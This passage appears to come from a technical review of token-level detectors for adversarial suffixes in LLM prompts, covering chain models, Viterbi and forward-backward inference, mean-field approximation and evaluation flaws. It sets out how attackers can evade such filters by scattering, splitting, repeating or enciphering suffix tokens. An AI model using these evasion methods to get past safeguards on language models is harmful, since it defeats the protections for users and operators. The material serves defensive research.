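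A span at the end of a prompt gets a smaller penalty because the objective adds nothing when the prompt stops mid-span. Nothing about attacks requires this difference. A defender could remove it by placing an imaginary ordinary token before and after the prompt, so that every span involves two label changes, and then choosing $\lambda$ to suit the two-change penalty. With $\lambda=10$, the 3-nat attack would then need seven tokens to be flagged, except at the very start, where it would need eight because the first token adds little.

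The penalty also depends on which text the defender scores. If the detector scores the email alone, as the perplexity filter in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* did, an injection at the end of the email is also at the end of the sequence. If the user's question follows the email in the same sequence, the injection is in the middle and the penalty is 20 nats higher.

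None of this helps detect an injected instruction written in plain English. Its tokens count towards the ordinary label, so no value of $\lambda$ would make the detector mark them as an adversarial span.

### Scattered, split and prompt-filling attacks

The detector depends on adversarial tokens forming a contiguous block, which an attacker may break up. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a suffix, an insertion of one or more blocks anywhere in the prompt, and an "infusion" of tokens at arbitrary positions. Its defence erases possible adversarial tokens and runs a safety filter on what remains. For a 100-token prompt with up to 20 adversarial tokens, it has to check 20 shortened versions for a suffix, about 2,000 for a single inserted block, and more than $10^{20}$ for scattered tokens, so contiguity matters for this defence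 too.

In 2023, Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that scattered its tokens. Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026) have since developed *SlotGCG*, which spreads optimised tokens over several positions. They report that its attacks get past input filters more often than earlier ones.

The chain model can detect 20 adversarial tokens easily or miss them all, depending on their arrangement. The table assumes 3 nats of net evidence per token, the default $\lambda$, and long stretches of ordinary text between blocks.

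| Arrangement of 20 tokens | Net evidence per block | Price per block | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block at the end | 60 | 20 | marked |
| One block in the middle | 60 | 40 | marked |
| Two blocks of 10 in the middle | 30 | 40 | both missed |
| Four blocks of 5 in the middle | 15 | 40 | all missed |
| Twenty single tokens | 3 | 40 | all missed |

Setting $\lambda$ to zero would flag every token in the table, but also every typo and rare name in the prompt. Hu and colleagues therefore suggest a lower $\lambda$ where attacks are likely to be short, and they list contiguity as one of their method's main assumptions.

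Blocks are easier to detect when they are close together, because the detector can mark them and the ordinary words between them as one span. Two blocks of ten tokens have joint evidence of 60 nats. Two ordinary tokens between them, each with a surprisal of 3 nats, reduce this to about 46, which is still above the 40 needed for detection. A third ordinary token brings it just below 40, and the detector misses both blocks. *PromptLocate* (2025), a method for locating injected prompts in documents, checks gaps in a separate step. It splits the document into segments, looks for those that contain injected instructions, and then examines the text between them, because an attack may be spread over several segments.

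An attack that fills the whole prompt presents the opposite problem. The all-ordinary and all-adversarial labellings contain no boundaries, so $\lambda$ doesn't affect the comparison between them, and the adversarial labelling is chosen only if the average surprisal exceeds 9.8 nats. Enciphered prompts can fall far short of that. They break into many short tokens, and if the language model adapts to single letters and gives all 26 equal probability, the surprisal is only 3.3 nats per token. The chain would then label the whole prompt ordinary. *Broken-Token* describes a filter better suited to this case, which flags prompts with unusually few characters per token.

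### Giving spans an explicit length

The chain also implies a distribution over attack lengths. Chiappa shows that if a label persists from one position to the next with a fixed probability $\pi$, a span has length $d$ with probability $\pi^{d-1}(1-\pi)$. This distribution is geometric, so the most probable length is always 1. If the average attack length is 20 tokens, a one-token attack is 2.6 times as probable as a 20-token one under this distribution. This fits suffixes poorly, because the attacker usually fixes their length before the search begins.

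In Hu and colleagues' prior, each additional adversarial token multiplies a span's weight by $e^{-\mu}$. If $\mu$ is positive, the weight falls geometrically with length. If $\mu=0$, all lengths have the same weight, and with the default of −1, each extra token makes the span 2.7 times more probable. No value of $\mu$ makes lengths around 20 more probable than both shorter and longer ones.

A hidden semi-Markov model draws a length from an explicit distribution whenever it enters a state, stays in that state until the length runs out, and then moves to another (*Bayesian Nonparametric Hidden Semi-Markov Models*, 2012). *Model-Based Clustering of Longitudinal Functional Data with Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (2026) considers shifted Poisson, shifted negative binomial and freely estimated distributions for these lengths, and notes that a geometric distribution gives the ordinary hidden Markov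 model.

The next table compares two distributions of span length, each with a mean of 20 tokens. Each entry is the negative logarithm of a length's probability, which the detector would add to the penalty for starting a span.

| Span length | Geometric | Shifted Poisson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 nats | 19.0 nats |
| 5 | 3.2 nats | 10.4 nats |
| 10 | 3.5 nats | 5.3 nats |
| 20 | 4.0 nats | 2.4 nats |
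| 40 | 5.0 nats | 10.8 nats |
| 100 | 8.1 nats | 86.6 nats |

Suppose that an attack again begins once in 100,000 tokens, which adds 11.5 nats to the penalty for labelling a span as an attack, and that there is no label bias. Under the geometric distribution, the penalty for a one-token attack is 14.5 nats, so a single bizarre token that exceeds the cut-off by 16 nats would count as an attack. Under the Poisson distribution, the penalty is 30.5 nats, so the token stays ordinary. The Poisson distribution makes real attacks only slightly harder to detect. If each token exceeds the cut-off by 2 nats, a span in the middle of a text needs nine tokens under the Poisson distribution and eight under the geometric one.

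The attacker may choose a different length. A 100-token attack at 2 nats per token provides more than enough evidence to trigger the Poisson version, but a single span of that length is so improbable under the model that the detector would instead mark three shorter spans separated by one-token gaps. A broader length distribution would reduce the problem. Chiappa describes a simple compromise, which replaces each state with several copies that the chain must pass through in order. This imposes a minimum length and produces a negative binomial distribution, while the model remains an ordinary Markov chain.

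Explicit lengths also cause problems at the edges of the text. If a detector splits a long document into pieces, a piece may begin in the middle of an attack, and the model needs a separate distribution for how much of the span remains. A geometric distribution avoids this because the expected remainder is the same however long the span has lasted. The standard semi-Markov algorithm is also slower. It takes time proportional to the square of the text's length, and for two labels and 1,000 tokens it needs about 500 times as many basic operations as the ordinary chain. Capping the span length reduces the work, but the defender still has to get the length distribution, most likely from past attacks. Hu and colleagues' uniform token distribution was meant to make past attacks unnecessary.

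## Computing the labels exactly and approximately

A prompt of 200 tokens has about $1.6\times10^{60}$ possible labellings, too many for a detector to score one at a time. Each label in Hu and colleagues' chain is linked only to the labels next to it, so the Viterbi algorithm can find the most probable labelling without scoring them all. The forward-backward algorithm uses the same structure to compute each token's marginal probability of being adversarial and the probability that the prompt contains no adversarial tokens.

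### A six-token example

This example uses a six-token prompt, a cut-off of 10.8 nats and no label bias ($\mu=0$). It treats the first token like the others to keep the arithmetic simple. The extra penalty for labelling token $t$ adversarial rather than ordinary is $a_t=\mu-\ell_t$, excluding any penalty for label changes.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 4 | 12 | 5 | 13 | 14 | 12 |
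| $a_t$ | 6.8 | −1.2 | 5.8 | −2.2 | −3.2 | −1.2 |

The all-ordinary labelling has a total of zero, so any labelling with a negative total is more probable. At $\lambda=0$ the detector marks every token with a negative $a_t$, which gives 010111. This labelling has 7.8 nats of evidence in its favour but changes label three times. Relabelling token 2 as ordinary gives 000111, which has 6.6 nats and only one change, and is more probable than 010111 once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.6. At $\lambda=4$ its total is $4 - 6.6 = -2.6$. Above $\lambda=6.6$ the penalty for even one change exceeds the evidence, so at $\lambda=20$ the most probable labelling is 000000, although four of the six tokens are above the cut-off.

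### The most probable labelling

Six tokens have only 64 labellings, which a computer could list. For longer prompts, the Viterbi algorithm builds the answer one token at a time. Let $\delta_t(c)$ be the lowest cost of any labelling of the first $t$ tokens that ends with label $c$. The algorithm starts with $\delta_1(0)=0$ and $\delta_1(1)=a_1$, and then computes

$$\delta_t(c_t)=\min_{c_{t-1}}\left[\delta_{t-1}(c_{t-1})+a_tc_t+\lambda|c_t-c_{t-1}|\right]$$

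Earlier labels affect later costs only through the label at position $t$. For each possible label at that position, the detector can therefore keep only the lowest-cost sequence leading to it. Here are the minimum costs for $\lambda=4$, with the previous label that achieved each one.

| Token | Cost if ordinary | Previous label | Cost if adversarial | Previous label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | 6.8 | – |
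| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 8.6 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | −1.4 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | −2.6 | 1 |

At token 4, for example, a labelling can arrive at the adversarial label in two ways. Staying adversarial from token 3 gives a total of 8.6 − 2.2 = 6.4, and switching from ordinary gives 0 + 4 − 2.2 = 1.8. The algorithm keeps the smaller total, 1.8, and records that the previous label was ordinary (0).

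After the last token, the algorithm picks the final label with the lower objective value and follows the recorded labels backwards. The value is −2.6 for label 1 and 0 for label 0, so token 6 is labeled adversarial. Tracing back from there gives label 1 for tokens 5 and 4 and label 0 for tokens 3, 2 and 1, so the result is 000111.

The backward step matters because the best label for a token can change when more text arrives. If the prompt had stopped at token 4, the all-ordinary labelling would have been the best by 1.8 nats.

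### Marginal probabilities and the chance of a clean prompt

The most probable labelling gives no indication of how close the alternatives were. To find out, Hu and colleagues replace the minimum in the recursion with a sum over both previous labels:

$$F_t(c_t)=-\log\sum_{c_{t-1}}\exp\left(-F_{t-1}(c_{t-1})-a_tc_t-\lambda|c_t-c_{t-1}|\right)$$

$F_t$ is called a free energy, a term from physics. $F_1$ has the same values as $\delta_1$, and $e^{-F_t(c)}$ is the total weight of all labellings of the first $t$ tokens that end in $c$. At $\lambda=4$, the labellings of the six-token prompt have a total weight of 1.09 when the last token is ordinary and 15.22 when it is adversarial. These sum to 16.31, so token 6 is adversarial with probability 15.22/16.31, or 0.93.

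The backward pass then fills in the other tokens. For each position from $n-1$ down to 1, it computes

$$p(c_t\mid c_{t+1})\propto\exp\left(-F_t(c_t)-\lambda|c_{t+1}-c_t|\right)$$

and averages these probabilities over the two possible values of $c_{t+1}$, weighted by the marginal probabilities it has already found. Textbook versions of forward-backward instead compute a separate set of sums from the end of the sequence and multiply the two sets, with the same result.

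Token 4 has a 0.14 probability of being adversarial based on the first four tokens alone. The backward pass raises this to 0.84 because tokens 5 and 6 are also surprising.

The probability that no token is adversarial comes from multiplying conditional probabilities along the chain:

$$p(\text{no adversarial token})=p(c_n=0)\prod_{i=1}^{n-1}p(c_i=0\mid c_{i+1}=0)$$

The probability that every token is ordinary can be computed from the forward pass alone. The all-ordinary labelling has a cost of zero and therefore a weight of 1, so its probability is 1 divided by the total weight of all labellings. In the example, this is 1/16.31, or about 0.061. The next table gives all the marginal probabilities for three coupling strengths.

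| λ | Token 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | No adversarial token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.769 | 0.003 | 0.900 | 0.961 | 0.769 | 0.0002 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.843 | 0.935 | 0.933 | 0.061 |
| 20 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.992 |

Multiplying the tokens' separate probabilities of being ordinary gives the wrong values for the last column. At $\lambda=4$ the product is 0.0007 instead of 0.061, because multiplying treats the labels of tokens 4, 5 and 6 as independent when they nearly always agree.

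Marking every token whose marginal probability exceeds 0.5 can also produce a labelling other than the most probable one. At $\lambda=6.7$, just above the switching point, the most probable labelling is 000000, while tokens 5 and 6 each have a marginal probability of 0.51. Each adversarial labelling is less probable than the clean one, but several mark those two tokens and their probabilities add up. A defender who wants one consistent span can use the Viterbi result, while the marginals are more useful for a heatmap or an adjustable alarm threshold.

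### Why both algorithms are fast

Each token has two possible labels, and so does the token before it, so each step involves four combinations regardless of the prompt's length. A 200-token prompt takes 199 steps and 796 combinations, and the backward pass adds a similar number. The work grows roughly in proportion to the length of the prompt, and Hu and colleagues give the running time of both algorithms as $O(n)$.

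The label recursions take far less computation than the surprisals. They need a few dozen arithmetic operations per token, while the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 needs about 250 million, using a common rule of thumb of two operations per parameter per token.

The only practical complication is that some weights are too small for standard floating-point numbers to represent. In a 200-token prompt of ordinary text with ratios of −7.8 nats, for example, the all-adversarial labelling has a weight of about $e^{-1560}$. Working with free energies, which are logarithms, avoids the problem.

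### The mean-field approximation

Mean-field approximation replaces the joint distribution of the labels with a simpler one in which the labels are independent. Write $m_i$ for the probability that this simpler distribution $Q$ gives to token $i$ being adversarial. The method chooses these values to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $Q$ to the true posterior $P$, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. For the chain, the divergence is

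$$\begin{aligned}D(Q\,\|\,P)=&\sum_i\left[m_i\log m_i+(1-m_i)\log(1-m_i)\right]+\sum_i a_im_i\\&+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\left[m_i(1-m_{i+1})+(1-m_i)m_{i+1}\right]+\text{constant}\end{aligned}$$

The first sum rewards uncertainty, the second adds the evidence, and the third is the expected penalty for label changes. Setting the derivative with respect to $m_i$ to zero gives

$$\log\frac{m_i}{1-m_i}=-a_i+\lambda\sum_{j\in N(i)}(2m_j-1)$$

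where $N(i)$ contains the one or two tokens next to token $i$. Since $-a_i=\ell_i-\mu$, each probability is a logistic function of the token's own net evidence plus pressure from its neighbours:

$$m_i=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-(\ell_i-\mu)-\lambda\sum_{j\in N(i)}(2m_j-1)\right)}$$

A neighbour that is certainly adversarial adds $\lambda$ to the evidence, one that is certainly ordinary subtracts $\lambda$, and one with probability 0.5 of being adversarial has no effect. Each token's probability depends on its neighbours' probabilities, which are also unknown, so the method starts from a guess and repeats the update until the values stop changing.

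When $\lambda=4$ and the iteration starts from each token's own evidence, it converges to the right labelling for the six tokens, but its probabilities are too extreme. It gives token 5 a probability above 0.9999, compared with an exact value of 0.935. Because $Q$ treats the labels as independent, it puts the probability that no token is adversarial at about two in 100 million, compared with a true value of six in 100. If the iteration starts with all the probabilities near zero, it converges to a different solution, in which no token has a probability above 0.07.

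The choice of starting values matters even more at $\lambda=20$. If all six probabilities start close to 0, even token 5, the most suspicious, stays at practically zero, because its two neighbours subtract 40 nats from the 3.2 nats of evidence that it is adversarial. If all six start close to 1, token 1 has 6.8 nats of evidence that it is ordinary, but its neighbour adds 20 nats towards adversarial, and its probability stays above 0.99999. The all-ordinary and all-adversarial labellings are therefore both nearly fixed points of the update, even though the exact posterior gives them probabilities of 0.992 and 0.008.

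With strong coupling, the outcome can depend even on the order in which the detector updates the tokens:

| Starting values | Order of updates | Result at λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | left to right | all ordinary |
| All 0.5 | right to left | all adversarial |
| Each token's own evidence | left to right | all adversarial |
| Each token's own evidence | right to left | all adversarial |
| Each token's own evidence | all at once | never settles |

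In the last case, the first three labels flip back and forth indefinitely, because each token's update uses its neighbours' old values while those values are changing too. Updating one token at a time prevents this, since no single update can increase the divergence, but the method can still stop at the wrong fixed point. A defender could run it from both extremes and keep the solution with the lower divergence, which here is the clean labelling, by 4.8 nats. For a chain, the exact recursions give the right answer without restarts.

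### Mean-field inference on machine-written text

*Beyond Raw Detection Scores* (Wu, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same model to detect text written by a language model. Each token has a hidden label, 0 for human and 1 for machine, and an existing detector supplies the evidence. Machine-written text tends to be easier to predict than human text, so predictability is evidence for label 1, the reverse of the case for gibberish suffixes.

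In Wu and colleagues' Markov random field, giving a token a label adds an energy equal to the negative logarithm of the existing detector's probability for that label, or of a score rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each pair of adjacent tokens adds $w$ to the energy if their labels differ and subtracts $w$ if they match, so $w$ takes the place of $\lambda/2$ in the mean-field update. They then let the strength depend on the two labels, which gives a two-by-two table of weights that they learn from labelled texts.

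They motivate the links with measurements on several datasets, including one in Chinese. Adjacent tokens had more similar detection scores than tokens further apart, and scores near the beginning of a text fluctuated more than later ones. To allow for the unstable start, they multiply a neighbour's influence by a position weight

$$\beta(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(t-t_0)}}$$

and apply the same weight again to the final scores. The default is $t_0=30$, so token 20 counts for almost nothing, token 30 for half and token 40 for nearly its full value. This would be a poor choice for prompts. A 20-token suffix after a 14-token request would have a combined weight of about 4.5 tokens, and an attack in the first 20 tokens would nearly vanish.

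The experiments used four datasets: student essays, Reuters news articles, answers to the TruthfulQA questions, and DetectRL, which mixes abstracts, news, stories and reviews. GPT-2 computed the token scores, and a tenth of each dataset was used for training. The table shows average results on the essays, with weights learned from GPT4All's text and tested on text from six models. "Caught" means the share of machine-written texts detected at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human texts.

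| Original detector | AUROC before | AUROC after | Caught before | Caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.962 | 0.978 | 52% | 78% |
| Average entropy | 0.839 | 0.890 | 6% | 31% |
| DetectGPT | 0.441 | 0.920 | 0.2% | 37% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.691 | 0.799 | 4% | 27% |

DetectGPT compares a text's probability with that of slightly altered copies, and Fast-DetectGPT replaces those alterations with sampling that takes less compute. Calibration improved detection in 91.4% of 888 combinations of detector, training source and test source. It also helped when an attacker had misspelt words to evade detection, raising the AUROC for average log-probability from 0.61 to 0.78. But on essays written by Claude, it lowered the AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT from 0.75 to 0.59.

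It is less clear how much of this improvement came from linking neighbours. When Wu and colleagues removed the components one at a time, the position weights accounted for most of the improvement in detectors that average log-probabilities or ranks. Those detectors are the closest to surprisal-based ones for prompts. The neighbour links were the main source of improvement for DetectGPT and Fast-DetectGPT, which compare several versions of a text.

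The right coupling also depended on the kind of text. Weights learned on news summaries often did worse on abstracts, stories and reviews. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the summaries' dense style, in which adjacent scores differ more. A $\lambda$ tuned on one kind of prompt may also do worse on another.

The update rule is a further difficulty. The paper derives the usual mean-field equation, which includes a token's own evidence at every step, but the iterative version it prints replaces that evidence with the token's value from the previous step. The original evidence then enters only at the start, while the influence of neighbouring tokens accumulates with each iteration. On the six-token prompt at $\lambda=4$, without the position weights, this rule gives token 3 a value of about 0.18, compared with 0.001 under the ordinary mean-field update and 0.011 under exact inference. This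 may help explain why performance could fall after too many iterations, which the paper attributes to oversmoothing. Wu and colleagues recommend ten iterations.

In the follow-up *Multi-Level Contextual Token Relation Modeling for Machine-Generated Text Detection*, Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026) add statistics of the whole text, such as how much the scores vary after the opening tokens. They divide each statistic into ten ranges, look up how often training texts in that range were machine-written, and add the average of these shares to the calibrated score. On the essays, the share of texts caught rose from 78% to 83% for average log-probability and from 37% to 82% for DetectGPT. These averages leave out one of the six source models.

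The follow-up also makes the neighbour-based calibration look less dependable. On TruthfulQA, it reports that the calibration alone cut the share caught by DetectGPT from 38% to 0.6%, whereas the earlier paper reported a rise from 38% to 76% on a slightly larger set of source models. The AUROC in the follow-up fell only from 0.84 to 0.81. For the share caught to be 0.6% at that AUROC, the highest-scoring 1% of human texts must have outscored nearly all the machine-written ones. The discrepancy affects only some detectors, since the two papers report the same calibrated results for average log-probability on each model.

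### Is exact inference infeasible?

Forward-backward computes the exact marginals of Wu and colleagues' model in time proportional to $N$, the number of tokens, because the model is a chain in which each token is linked only to the tokens immediately before and after it. Wu and colleagues justify their approximation by saying that the $2^N$ possible labellings make exact computation infeasible, and the follow-up calls exact inference intractable, but both claims are wrong for this model. The position weights don't alter this, because they only change the strength of each link, and neither do unequal weights for human and machine neighbours.

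An appendix to the first paper acknowledges that forward-backward takes $O(N)$ time but gives two other reasons for avoiding it. One is that a Markov chain runs in one direction and can't easily use later context without complex multi-pass algorithms. However, forward-backward needs only one extra pass to use later context, the one that raised token 4 from 0.14 to 0.84.

The other reason is speed. Forward-backward processes tokens in order, while the mean-field update can process them all at once on a graphics processor. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *AIN*, approximate a linear-chain conditional random field for the same reason, and report decoding 12.7 times faster on long sentences with competitive accuracy.

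The exact recursion can also run in parallel. Each token has a small table containing one weight for each pair of previous and current labels, and combining the tables of adjacent tokens gives a table for the whole stretch. The grouping doesn't affect the result, so a computer can combine the tables for tokens 1 and 2 at the same time as those for tokens 3 and 4, then merge the results. *Temporal Parallelization of Inference in Hidden Markov Models* (2021) applies this idea, called a parallel scan, and reduces the number of successive steps from order $T$ to order $\log T$ for a sequence of length $T$. With enough processors, 1,000 tokens need about 20 rounds instead of 1,000.

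Wu and colleagues also tested a version of their calibration based on a hidden Markov model. On the essays, the average AUROC for log-probability was 0.962 without calibration, 0.963 with the hidden Markov model and 0.978 with the mean-field version. Running the detector on the test texts took 61, 91 and 73 seconds, respectively, so their sequential implementation of the hidden Markov model was slower than the mean-field version. The AUROCs are weak evidence of whether approximation helps or hurts detection, because the two calibrated versions use different models. A fair test would keep the random field and its weights fixed and change only the inference method.

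*Benchmarking Approximate Inference Methods for Neural Structured Prediction* (2019) compares gradient descent and trained inference networks with Viterbi on other labelling tasks, using a scoring function chosen so that Viterbi is exact. This separates search error, where a method misses the best-scoring labelling, from model error, where the best-scoring labelling is itself wrong.

### When approximation is needed

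Approximation becomes useful when the links no longer form a chain. A defender might link distant tokens, for example to detect an attack split into two blocks that are each too short to be marked on their own. If every label is linked to the previous $k$ labels, the exact recursion has to track $2^k$ combinations instead of two. That is easy for $k=3$, which gives eight combinations, but $k=20$ gives more than a million.

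Computing the labels is harder still when every pair of tokens is linked. A 200-token prompt then has 19,900 links instead of 199, and they form loops, so no single label separates the earlier tokens from the later ones. *Mean Field inference of CRFs based on GAT* (2022) gives the update for fully connected models. It has the same form as the update for a chain, except that each token is influenced by all the others, with a strength that depends on how similar their features are.

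An alternative, loopy belief propagation, passes the same kind of messages as forward-backward along every link. It is exact on a chain, but on a graph with loops it can count a token's evidence more than once, which makes the probabilities overconfident, and the messages may never converge. It often gives better marginals than mean-field because it tracks pairs of labels, but it has no general guarantees.

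Sampling makes no independence assumption. Gibbs sampling, for instance, repeatedly redraws one label at a time given its neighbours, and the share of draws in which a token is adversarial approaches its true marginal. This can take an enormous amount of time when coupling is strong. In the six-token prompt at $\lambda=20$, a sampler that starts from the all-ordinary labelling would switch token 6 to adversarial with a probability of about seven in a billion per attempt, and the other tokens are even less likely to switch. The sampler would practically never visit the all-adversarial labelling, even though that labelling has a true probability of 0.8%.

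Variational methods such as mean-field turn inference into an optimisation over simpler distributions. They are usually faster than sampling, but their error doesn't disappear with more computing time, since the true posterior may not be among these distributions.

If $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are unknown, a defender can average the exact answers over plausible pairs of values, giving more weight to pairs that explain the tokens better. For any fixed pair, the forward pass gives the total weight of all labellings, and the same recursion with the evidence set to zero gives the prior's normalising constant. Their ratio measures how well that pair explains the tokens. Suppose a defender considers $\lambda=4$ and $\lambda=20$ equally plausible before seeing the six-token prompt. The tokens are about 15 times as probable under $\lambda=4$, and averaging the two exact answers with weights in that ratio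 gives a probability of 0.12 that the prompt is clean. A grid of 100 pairs would take 100 fast passes over the surprisals, which the language model has to compute only once. Approximation is worth considering when there are many unknown parameters, such as a separate coupling for each type of text or token.

Hu and colleagues compute their token labels exactly. Alshaalan and Rodrigues use a CUSUM detector, which keeps a single running total and has no joint distribution of labels to approximate. No published detector of adversarial prompts appears to infer token labels by mean-field approximation, loopy belief propagation or sampling.

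## Tests on machine-optimised suffixes

In 2023, Hu and colleagues ran the first test of the chain model on suffixes from the original GCG attack. Because their inference is exact, any mistakes come from the model's assumptions.

### 107 attacks and 107 clean requests

Hu and colleagues generated 107 suffixes with GCG and attached them to requests from Zou and colleagues. Another 107 requests without suffixes served as negatives. They computed the surprisals with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and set $\lambda=20$ and $\mu=-1$ by hand.

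At the prompt level, both the optimisation version, which outputs the most probable labelling, and the probabilistic version, which outputs marginal probabilities, classified all 214 prompts correctly.

The token-level scores depend on which version of the paper one reads. The first, from November 2023, has much lower figures than the later revision:

| Paper and method | Token precision | Token recall | IoU |
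|---|---|---|---|
| First version, optimisation | 0.6287 | 0.7946 | 0.5408 |
| First version, probabilistic | 0.6250 | 0.7822 | 0.5324 |
| Revision, probabilistic | 0.8995 | 0.9839 | 0.8864 |

For a suffix of 20 tokens, the revised scores correspond to about 0.3 missed tokens and 2.2 ordinary tokens wrongly marked. The first version's probabilistic scores correspond to 4.4 missed tokens and 9.4 wrongly marked. None of the clean requests triggered an alarm, so the wrongly marked tokens must come from requests with a suffix, and are probably unusual words right before it.

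A detector that recognises every attack but marks the whole prompt would have an IoU of 20/34, or 0.59, on a 14-token request with a 20-token suffix. The first version's scores are below this crude baseline, while the revised score of 0.89 is far above it, so only the revised figures show that the chain model can locate a suffix.

### Eight scoring models

Hu and colleagues repeated the test with four sizes of GPT-2 and four Llama 2 models. The first version of their paper lists the same token-level scores for all eight, to four decimal places. Separate runs are very unlikely to produce identical scores, because GPT-2 and Llama 2 split text into different tokens, so even the number of tokens in a suffix differs. Most likely, one model's results ended up in every row.

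The first version of the paper found no significant improvement from larger models. The revision reports that larger models identify adversarial prompts better, but that the smallest GPT-2 already classifies every test prompt correctly and locates the adversarial tokens satisfactorily. Hu and colleagues therefore still recommend the small model for practical use.

For this comparison, they tuned both parameters separately for each model. They tried 41 values of $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 2,000, each about 26% larger than the last, and 21 values of $\mu$ from −5 to 5. Of the 861 combinations, they chose the one with the highest IoU for the optimisation version. The last column of the next table gives the number of tokens that a suffix needs before the detector marks it with the chosen values, if each token's surprisal exceeds $\log|\Sigma|$ by 2 nats.

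| Scoring model | λ | μ | Tokens needed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M | 15.89 | 0.0 | 8 |
| GPT-2 355M | 10.02 | −1.0 | 4 |
| GPT-2 774M | 20.0 | 0.0 | 11 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 15.89 | −0.5 | 7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.32 | −1.5 | 2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.96 | −2.0 | 2 |
| Llama 2 chat 7B | 6.32 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Llama 2 chat 13B | 7.96 | −2.0 | 2 |

The Llama 2 models ended up with lower coupling than any of the GPT-2 models, possibly because they predict ordinary text better, which leaves fewer isolated surprises for the coupling to smooth over. But the values in the last column range from 2 tokens to 11, which also suggests that the data do little to determine how short a span the detector should mark. The test set apparently had no attacks short enough for an insensitive setting to miss, and few clean prompts that a sensitive setting would wrongly flag.

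The sensitive settings would cause false alarms on some honest requests. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so with $\mu=-2$ the cut-off is at most 8.4 nats. If an honest request ends in a rare surname that splits into two tokens of 12 and 13 nats, their net evidence is about 8.3 nats, which exceeds the 7.96 needed for one label change. The 13B model would therefore raise an alarm.

### How much the perfect verdicts prove

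With zero errors on 107 clean requests, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 2.8%, at 95% confidence. The same bound applies to the rate of missed attacks. Both bounds assume that future prompts resemble the test prompts, which is doubtful for the clean ones.

The negatives were short requests in plain English, so they didn't test the chain model on code, web addresses or mathematics, which *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* lists as likely causes of false alarms in perplexity filters. A long random string can also trigger the chain model, and this test doesn't measure how often that would happen in real traffic. Suffixes also make prompts longer (a 20-token suffix turns a 14-token request into a 34-token prompt), so if the requests were all about equally short, a program that only counted tokens could have separated many of the attacks from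 the clean requests.

Hu and colleagues don't describe a held-out set of prompts, kept out of the parameter search and used only for the final scores. Overfitting to individual suffixes is probably slight, since a model with two adjustable numbers can't memorise 107 suffixes. But the tuned values may suit this mixture of short requests and GCG suffixes and fail on another. Khachaturov and Mullins (2025) collected 419,429 different suffixes from GCG and two related generators for the trained filter in *Adversarial Suffix Filtering*. They used about 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, and also kept two collections of harmful requests out of training. Alshaalan and Rodrigues have only about a thousand attacks per model, but they choose each threshold on four-fifths of the prompts and score it on the remaining fifth, repeating this for each fifth.

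All 107 suffixes came from one attack program, GCG, which produces a single block of improbable tokens, as the chain model assumes. In their limitations section, Hu and colleagues name high perplexity and contiguity as their two main assumptions and say that the method may need revision if attackers generate prompts differently. Soon afterwards, attackers did so with programs that optimise suffixes for fluency.

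The experiment also didn't include a perplexity filter on the same prompts. Jain and colleagues' windowed filter had caught every GCG prompt in its own test, so perfect recall on GCG suffixes doesn't show that the chain improves the verdict. A fair comparison would set all the detectors to the same false-positive rate, then compare their verdicts and the locations they flag.

The chain should detect suffixes better than average surprisal does when the attacker repeats text. According to Khachaturov and Mullins, Liao and Sun broke perplexity-based detection by repeating the prompt or the suffix. A language model predicts repeated text easily, so extra copies of a request lower the prompt's average surprisal. The surprisals of the suffix's tokens can stay high, so the chain can still mark it. Hu and colleagues did not test this case.

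### A posterior probability called a p-value

The detector's overall value for a prompt is the posterior probability that no token is adversarial, $P(c_1=\dots=c_n=0\mid x)$, although Hu and colleagues call it a "p-value". For the request about stealing from a charity, it is 0.99997 without a suffix and $9.8\times10^{-28}$ with one.

Here the null hypothesis is that the prompt is clean, so a p-value is the probability that a clean prompt would look at least as suspicious as the observed one. Calculating it requires no prior and no model of attacks. If a detector produced exact p-values, 5% of clean prompts would get a value below 0.05 and half would get one below 0.5. The posterior probability that a prompt is clean should instead be close to 1 for nearly all clean prompts, so a defender who rejects every prompt with a posterior below 0.05 can't expect a false-positive rate of 5%. The actual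 rate could be much lower, or higher if the scoring model handles some kinds of clean text badly.

The posterior also depends on the prior. Suppose the suffix example used the default settings and nearly all the posterior weight lies on labellings that mark the same 20 tokens at the end. With the prompt and surprisals unchanged, replacing the defaults with the values tuned for the same GPT-2 model ($\lambda=15.89$, $\mu=0$) removes 20 nats of support for the adversarial label and lowers the penalty for the label change by 4.11 nats. The probability of a clean prompt rises by a factor of $e^{15.89}$, or about 8 million, to $8\times10^{-21}$.

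Something close to a p-value can be recovered by taking the prior odds out. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{attack}\mid x)}{P(\text{clean}\mid x)}=\frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{clean})}\times B(x)$$

The Bayes factor $B(x)$ is the probability of the tokens if the prompt contains an attack, divided by their probability if it is clean. The numerator averages over all labellings with at least one adversarial token, weighted by the prior. If clean prompts followed the language model's probabilities, and $\Sigma$ were the whole vocabulary, the average of $B$ over clean prompts would be 1. Because $B$ is never negative, it would then reach $1/\alpha$ on at most a share $\alpha$ of clean prompts (for example, 1,000 on at most one in 1,000), so $1/B$ would be a valid, if cautious, p-value.

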